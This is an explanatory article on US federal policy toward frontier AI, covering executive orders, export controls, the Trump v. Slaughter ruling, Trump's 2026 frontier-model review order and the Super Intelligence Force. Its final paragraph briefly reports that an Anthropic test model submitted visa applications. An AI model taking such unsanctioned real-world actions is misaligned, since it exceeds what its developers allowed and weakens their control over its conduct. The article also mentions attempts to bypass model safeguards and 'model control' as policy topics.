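# Presidential task forces and standing regulators in US policy on frontier AI

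## Where the US government's power over AI companies comes from

Federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from two kinds of sources. The first kind is close to the president and depends on his continuing interest. It includes executive orders, task forces, special advisers, and private individuals with access to him. The second kind consists of permanent agencies that Congress created by law and that continue from one president to the next. The two kinds differ most in what they can make a private company do. This matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

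The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out. An order from the president or another federal official binds a company only if it rests on a statute or, more rarely, on a power that the Constitution gives the president directly. A company can ask a court to decide whether an order has either basis.

### From statute to enforcement

Congress usually gives the federal government power over companies by passing a statute. The statute names or creates an agency and sets out what it may regulate and with what tools. The agency then writes more detailed rules and enforces them by investigating, granting or refusing licences, imposing fines and going to court.

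The export controls on advanced computer chips, which companies need to train AI models, are an example of the chain. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress let the executive restrict exports for national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, runs the controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

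The president has some influence over each source of this power, but the kind of influence varies. He can propose legislation and sign or veto bills. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Congress was free to ignore it. The president also proposes a budget and directs how agencies use the money they receive, but Congress appropriates the funds.

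The president's main power over agencies is to appoint and remove the people who run them, though the Senate must confirm the most senior appointees. Until recently, Congress could protect some of them from dismissal. The standard example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. Five commissioners lead it for staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). By statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two commissioners without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to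 three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in the name of the United States, and that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president.

The ruling matters for any future AI regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service concluded that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It noted that the Court counts carrying out a congressional mandate "against private parties" as executive power. That description would cover an agency that could license or fine AI companies. The Federal Reserve seems to be the exception. The research service reads a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding the protection of the Fed's governors, while the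 law firm Gibson Dunn describes a narrower decision, in which the Court declined to suspend an order that had put one governor back in office. On either reading, the exception rests on the Fed's special history, which a new AI commission would lack.

Congress has other means of restraint. It can abolish an agency, split it or take powers back, though Justice Gorsuch wrote in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that shrank his own authority. It can also require a quorum, so that a commission with too many empty seats cannot act, or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party needs votes from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules could keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. The Court also left open whether the president may himself dismiss lower officials appointed by a department head.

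In rulemaking and enforcement, the president instructs and coordinates agencies. He can tell an agency to propose or repeal a rule, and his Office of Management and Budget reviews the important drafts. He can also tell agencies which existing laws to prioritize. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Congress had already made this conduct illegal, so the order created no new crime.

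A broad statute still leaves agencies plenty of discretion. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. By November Commerce was tightening the rules on remote access, while members of Congress were still circulating drafts of a stricter chip law. Agencies also choose whom to pursue. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

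### How a rule comes to bind, and how a court can undo it

Agencies make most binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the statute that gives it the power.
2. Anyone may send comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. Companies, trade associations, universities and private citizens all do.
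3. The agency considers the comments, then amends the proposal, drops it or keeps it. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with its reasons and answers the significant objections.
4. The rule takes effect, ordinarily no sooner than 30 days after publication.

The process often takes a year or more. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must generally go through the same steps again, so a new president cannot simply cancel his predecessor's regulations. But an agency may skip the comments if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress also exempted export controls from most of the act, so Commerce can issue a chip rule first and hear from the public afterwards.

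A company harmed by an agency's rule can sue. Judges can set the rule aside if Congress didn't give the agency the power to make it, if the agency didn't follow the required steps, or if it didn't give a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, whereas they previously deferred to an agency's reasonable reading. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so a company challenging them has narrower grounds, such as a claim under the Constitution.

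This procedure does not bind the president, who need not publish a draft or answer comments. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow direct review of his actions. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that challengers usually sue the agency that carries out the president's instruction instead, and that the court can set aside the agency's action if it conflicts with a statute.

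### Directives, temporary bodies, czars, networks and agencies

Journalists and officials use the names of these instruments loosely. Readers can better tell them apart by checking who created each one, whom it can bind, and what ends it.

A presidential directive is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It may be called an executive order, a proclamation or a memorandum, but Richards finds no clear difference in substance between them. In June 2026 Trump used an executive order for AI and cybersecurity, and a memorandum for AI in the armed forces and intelligence services (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). An agency rule can bind companies, whereas an executive order governs officials and usually affects private people "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. An order is also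 easier to end than a rule, because any later president can revoke it. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order of October 2023, and then instructed his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile). The review was necessary because revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it.

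A temporary body is a task force, commission or office that the executive or Congress sets up for a limited job or a limited time. It usually has no power over private firms, and it ends when it has reported, when its deadline passes, or when its sponsor loses interest. People can easily confuse it with a standing agency because it may sit inside one and borrow its staff. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. (The Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence since September 2026. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that most publications have not adopted the term.) A prosecutor on the task force can charge a hacker, but his power to do so comes from the criminal code and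 his post in the department, and he had it before he joined the task force.

"Czar" is the press's word for an official who coordinates one issue for the president across many agencies. The president picks the czar and can dismiss him at any time. A czar usually has no statutory power over the agencies he coordinates, let alone over companies, though he can also be the head of an agency. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) uses the word for Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October 2026 to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Clayton's intelligence post is statutory, but its authority covers intelligence work, not the release of commercial AI models.

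An informal network consists of people who shape decisions through personal access, whether or not they hold office. It differs from a czar's office or an official advisory committee in that no formal act creates it and it has no power to bind anyone. It lasts only as long as the access does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cultivated a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration allowed the H200 sales. The timing is consistent with influence but does not prove it, and such influence rarely leaves the kind of record that a rulemaking does.

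A standing agency is a permanent part of government with its own staff and budget. A standing regulator is a standing agency with statutory power to bind private firms. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standing agency but not a regulator, because the technical standards it publishes are voluntary. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a regulator. It can refuse a company an export licence, and a company that exports without a required licence risks fines and prosecution. Congress provides for both agencies by law, and abolishing either would generally require another law, although a hostile administration can leave posts empty and enforce little.

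Some offices fall between these categories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is part of NIST, a permanent agency. But the commerce secretary gave it its present name and mission by announcement. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes a programme of guidelines and voluntary agreements with developers.

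### Why frontier AI strains this machinery

No federal statute requires a licence for an AI model. That was still true at the start of December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, listed safety duties for frontier developers among the proposals awaiting the Congress that sits from January 2027. Trump's June 2026 order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. AI companies remain subject to general laws on fraud, computer crime, competition and exports, but Congress wrote most of these with other products in mind.

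Developers also replace their leading models within months, so a rule that takes a year or more to write may describe models that nobody sells anymore. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a federal bill that would stop states from legislating for three years.

Even defining a frontier model is awkward. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold is easy to check, but it may become outdated if developers later achieve the same abilities with less computation. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) instead decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of its skill in cyber operations. This approach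 can keep up with the technology, but outsiders cannot see where the threshold is.

Testing what a model can do also requires access to it, and the government depends on the companies for that access. The people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. Under the June order, a developer may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. CAISI's testing also depends on voluntary agreements. A regulator with statutory powers could demand documents and access, but it would still need people who could make sense of what it obtained.

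Meanwhile, temporary bodies have multiplied. According to Broadband Breakfast, a December 2025 order from Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The June 2026 order called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would share and repair software vulnerabilities. The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Of the main federal bodies working on frontier AI between 2023 and December 2026, only the FTC and BIS have statutory power to regulate firms.

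| Body | Date | Legal basis | Power to bind firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Since 1914 | Federal Trade Commission Act and some 80 statutes in all | Yes |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Present powers since 2018 | Export Control Reform Act | Yes, over exports |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce Department decision, following Biden's order of October 2023 | No |
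| Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Named in an order of January 2025 | Presidential appointment | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Since June 2025 | Commerce secretary's decision, within NIST | No |
| Justice Department task force on state AI laws | Ordered 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | No; it challenges state laws |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Ordered 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | No; firms take part voluntarily |
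| Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October 2026 | President's announcement | None from any statute |
| Justice Department Super Intelligence Task Force | Announced 5 November 2026 | Department's decision | None of its own; prosecutors apply existing criminal law |

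## What an executive order can and cannot command

An executive order binds officials, but it can bind a private company only under a power that the law already provides. The best-known test of this limit came in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. The secretary obeyed, and the steel companies sued him. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to seize the mills.

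Judges still use the test that Justice Jackson set out in his concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes.

Any clause of an order on AI is easier to understand once the reader knows which official has to act and which statute, if any, lets that official require something of a company. Without such a statute, the official can ask, offer help or offer to buy, but a company may refuse. A statute supported the central demand on developers in Biden's main AI order, but none supports the review of frontier models in Trump's order of June 2026.

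### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In most of it he told agencies to write guidance, hire specialists or study a problem, but in section 4.2 he told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies. For this he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise government orders and expand the production of goods needed for national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the government obtain information from companies, by survey or subpoena, to administer the act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used this power to survey defence suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

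The duty applied to companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The commerce secretary could replace both figures. A company above the threshold had to report, on a continuing basis:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training from sabotage and intrusion;
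- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they run well below the maximum speed.

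Biden's order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. At the end of January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to do so. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tried to make the requirement a standing rule. In September 2024 it proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months, and that they answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The comment period closed in October, but BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule went no further, although other work that agencies had done under the order survived the rescission.

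Critics argued that Biden's executive order on AI stretched the Defense Production Act. They said Congress wrote the act so that the government could secure steel, munitions and other supplies, which has little to do with continuing reports on the safety of commercial software. Defenders answered that the government cannot plan for defence without knowing what its industrial base can make, and that frontier AI is now part of that base. The two sides disagreed about how much information the government needs "to administer" a law about production, and no court settled the question before Trump rescinded the order.

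Even on the defenders' reading, section 705 let Commerce demand a red-team report but gave it no authority to block the model if the report was alarming. An executive order can put a statutory power to new use, but it cannot add licensing authority to a statute that only allows the government to collect information.

### The order of 2 June 2026, clause by clause

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as Executive Order 14409. Some accounts give the date as 21 May, the day of a signing that Trump cancelled. Others describe the review of models as compulsory, perhaps because the press reported in May that the administration was considering a mandatory review. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that some officials had spoken publicly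 of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before they can be sold. Both the May draft and the signed order rule out mandatory approval of this kind.

Section 3 of the White House text, on frontier models, assigns the work to the treasury secretary, the secretary of war through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary through NIST, and had 60 days, until 1 August 2026.

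Under section 3(a), these officials must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates these models after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The clause gives developers no way to contest a designation, though a designation alone does not require them to do anything.

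Under Section 3(b), officials "shall" design a voluntary framework that developers "would be able to" use. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition of a covered model. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. And it could work with the government to choose those partners, which would get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and banking. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release, but the period is counted back from the planned release to partners, so the public launch may be later.

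On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft of the order that called for access at least 90 days before public release. The signed order sets a maximum of 30 days.

Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. In the same month, the government used export controls to temporarily force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

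Under section 2 of the order, CISA must issue "Binding Operational Directives", but these bind civilian federal agencies, not companies. The treasury secretary must form the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities "in voluntary collaboration" with industry. Under section 5, the order can be carried out only with money Congress has already appropriated, and nobody can sue to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget request. It also warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

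### Whether the framework appeared, and who joined it

On 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say what was in it. The next day, officials discussed it with companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks who said that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The June order does not require it to. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

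"Complete" may also be an overstatement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 August officials were still working on testing standards and deciding what NIST and CISA would do.

It is harder to establish which companies joined. Reporters named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those at the meeting on 4 August, but attending a briefing does not show that a company agreed to hand over its models. That evening, Forlini (2026) wrote in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies "may choose to participate" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Two days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in the same magazine, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the companies present had agreed to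 the arrangement. An article on the AI Now Institute's website lists the same six companies as taking part in the process.

Reporters disagree about who had seen the text beforehand. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. The most likely reading is that the largest American developers accepted the framework in principle. Outsiders cannot check what any of them promised, because there is no published text or official list of participants.

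The September accord between Trump and six companies is a separate arrangement, and much more about it is public. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed, for example, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety.

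Most of what is known about the June framework comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites several people briefed on the August meetings, who said the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs. The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download.

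If these accounts are right, officials narrowed the order by excluding open models and may have widened it to cover national security risks in general. Trump's order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones, and to cyber capabilities rather than broader security risks. Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

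Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He argues that a company may feel unable to refuse even if the law lets it, so Section 3(c) does not resolve his objection. Whether he is right depends on the consequences of refusing. The government is a large customer, it helps choose the trusted partners, and it showed in June that it could stop a release by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. Thierer's claim would be easier to judge if a developer declined the review and then launched its model.

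It is also unclear how much the framework changed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) reported in May that five leading American developers had already agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. So a developer that submits a model for review may be doing roughly what it would have done without the order. But the order does shift authority, because the NSA director now uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers.

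### An order that officials could carry out with a keyboard

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434. The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

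The instruction is very easy for officials to follow because they control the documents, need no new money or expertise, and don't need any company's agreement. A White House aide can check compliance by opening a web page. Some officials adopted the new term before the order. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump called for the term at the United Nations on 22 September and that Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, used it there the next day. By November the Justice Department had put it in the name of a task force.

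Trump further reduced the cost by exempting existing regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential actions. The order applies only to "non-statutory documents", because a president cannot amend a law passed by Congress. It defines Super Intelligence using Congress's definition of artificial intelligence, so the two terms have the same legal meaning. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition, but only Congress can put it into statute. Journalists and companies can still use the term "AI".

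When an instruction is very easy to follow, officials' obedience is weak evidence that they would carry out a harder one, such as building a testing programme without staff or pressing a reluctant company for access to its model.

### Who writes executive orders

In *By Executive Order* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige tested whether executive orders are the president's own ideas, which the bureaucracy then accepts or resists. Using archives covering presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to George W. Bush, he traced the origins of more than 500 orders and coded each by how far the White House had centralised the work of writing it.

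He found that agencies outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serves the president directly, had drafted between 44 and 49 per cent of the orders almost entirely by themselves, according to figures quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book. Agencies often contributed to the remaining orders too. In the usual process, as described by Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, a proposal may start in the White House or in a department. The Office of Management and Budget then circulates it for review, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel checks that it is lawful.

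These numbers are a reason for caution in measuring presidential power by counting orders. If an agency wrote an order because it wanted the policy, its later compliance is little evidence that a president can move an agency that doesn't want it. Agencies can also soften an order without disobeying it, by commenting on the draft before it is issued. Rudalevige's explanation is that issuing an order takes work. A president has to find out what agencies know, bargain with them and settle disputes among them, and he is tempted to let them do the drafting when that is less work for him.

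The data end with George W. Bush, who left office in January 2009. They cannot show whether Trump, who signs many orders and has centralised much of his administration, follows the same pattern. The share of drafting also does not show who had the idea first, since a president may mention a goal and leave an agency to write the whole order.

### Are orders faster than rules?

People who favour governing AI by executive order often argue that a president can sign an order in an afternoon, whereas a rule may be out of date before it binds anyone. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

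A president can issue an order quickly because notice-and-comment requirements do not apply to him and legal review need not take long. Few agency rules go from first reports to final text within a month. Reports of a coming order on frontier models appeared in May 2026, and Trump signed it on 2 June, despite a cancelled ceremony and a change from 90 days to 30.

How quickly officials then act depends on the task. Renaming documents took days. Designing a framework took about 60 days by the White House's account, and somewhat longer counting the standards and agency roles that officials were still settling in mid-August. When an order requires an agency to write a rule, the president's signature only starts a slow procedure. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) treats the publication of a final rule as evidence that an agency has carried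 out an order. By that standard, BIS had not finished carrying out Biden's reporting clause nearly 15 months after he signed it.

| Order | Result, and time after signature | What companies had to do | Law behind the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110 (October 2023) | First compulsory reports: about 3 months. Proposed rule: more than 10 months. Final rule: never | Report large training runs and computing clusters | Defense Production Act |
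| 14409 (June 2026) | Framework: about 2 months, by the White House's account | Nothing; review is voluntary | None |
| 14434 (September 2026) | New wording: within days | Nothing | None needed |

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a finished order has the same effect as a finished rule. Trump's officials took about two months to produce a framework that any developer may decline. A binding rule that required developers to submit their models would have taken longer, if a statute allowed it at all. Biden's order is a fairer comparison because it did create a duty. Commerce imposed that duty within about three months because Congress had granted the power to demand information 70 years earlier, in section 705 of the Defense Production Act. An order without such a power behind it could not have created the duty, even with more time.

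Agencies can sometimes make rules quickly. Congress decides how much procedure an agency must follow, and it has sometimes required little, as with export controls. The Defense Production Act also exempts regulations issued under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, though it ordinarily requires at least 30 days for public comment. The time BIS took to draft its reporting rule and consider the comments therefore delayed the rule more than the legal minimum did.

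Speed also matters less if the policy soon ends. Biden's order lasted 448 days. If BIS had completed its rule, repealing it would normally have required a second round of notice and comment, and companies would have had to keep reporting in the meantime unless BIS chose not to enforce it. A president who expects his party to lose the next election therefore has reason to start the rulemaking on the day he signs the order.

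## Task forces, czars and commissions

When a president gives one job to several departments, nobody below him can make them work together. The June 2026 order on frontier models, for example, divided the work among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which answer to different people and act under different statutes. Presidents and Congress often create a temporary body to deal with this problem, and four forms of it matter in AI policy.

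| Form | Who sits on it | What it can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory commission | Mostly people from outside government | Gather evidence, publish a report, draft bills | Congress or an agency must adopt its proposals |
| Interagency task force | Officials from several departments | Share information, divide up work, agree on advice | Each agency must use its own powers and money |
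| Czar | One official, usually with a small staff | Call meetings, advise the president, press agencies in his name | Agency heads must comply, or the president must overrule them |
| Task force inside one department | That department's own staff | Coordinate cases and propose priorities | The department's head must back it, judges must agree, and only Congress can add powers |

An outside commission gets its influence from its members' reputations and the quality of its evidence. Congress sometimes gives a commission the power to subpoena witnesses, as it did for the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, but even that commission could only make recommendations. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most outside panels that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, and release their papers. The act exempts groups made up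 entirely of federal officials.

In September 2024 the Biden White House launched an interagency task force to coordinate policy on AI data centres, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. Task force members could agree that a project should get a permit quickly, but the agency responsible still had to decide the application under its own statute. Other task forces work mainly through publicity. Trump's task force on AI education has promoted a national student competition. More than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered for it by December 2025, according to the White House (2025).

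A czar's influence depends on agency heads believing that he speaks for the president, though a few czars have also had statutory power. During the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon put William Simon in charge of energy. Simon could direct oil companies' supplies because Congress had just passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act. A 1988 law gives the "drug czar" the weaker power to declare an agency's drug-control budget inadequate, but not to rewrite it.

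A task force inside one department has a simpler chain of command because one cabinet member can give orders to everyone on it. That official cannot give orders to another department, so this form suits work that one department already controls, such as prosecution.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force, on social media on 4 October 2026, five days after six technology companies signed his voluntary accord on AI safety. Its chair is Jay Clayton, Trump's second AI czar after the venture capitalist David Sacks. Clayton became director of national intelligence in August and ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term.

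He leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, a standing regulator. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. This may be its main advantage, because Wiles can bring disputes between departments to the president.

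The White House released little about the group's charter, so most of what is known comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which obtained the charter, and from outlets that repeated its account. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group must review the risks of AI and how companies now report breaches and hacks to the government. It must then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The group will also consider possible steps by Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

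The two accounts are compatible if the group is to start with current law and then look for gaps. The most important gap may be incident reporting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. The group can only recommend such a requirement.

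The rest of the remit includes finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply, according to the same article. The final report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are external participants.

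The role of the two outsiders, Sacks and Rice, affects how open the group has to be. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders bring a group of officials under the Federal Advisory Committee Act only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice only give advice, the group can keep meeting in private.

Clayton has 120 days to deliver the report, which makes it due on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts instead from the charter's adoption on 15 October, which would make it due on 12 February. The deadline is reportedly extendable. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* adds that, according to the White House, the group also exists for 120 days, so it may lapse around the time it reports.

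By early December the White House had not disclosed whether the group had a budget, staff or legal power of its own. Clayton seems to accept that it has no such power, since he told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. He has also said that he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, as they did for risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. But banks discuss their risks with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can penalise them, whereas an AI company can end its talks with Clayton's group without breaking any law.

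### What the force did in its first two months

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and divided its work. Michael took charge of reporting and response, Kupor of critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would oversee the accord with the companies. The leaders left the effects of AI on jobs to the Labor Department.

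They also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel. Clayton said that Sacks would lead it. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and "model control and accountability". The task force is itself a temporary advisory body with four months to assess the risks of AI, and asking the council to assess them first adds a step before anyone decides anything. The request may still be sensible, since the task force's leaders run large organisations and the council can call on scientists.

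NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which draws on a White House account of the meeting, reports that the participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. That same week, however, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders did not specify a penalty, and no general federal law on AI requires a developer to report such an incident.

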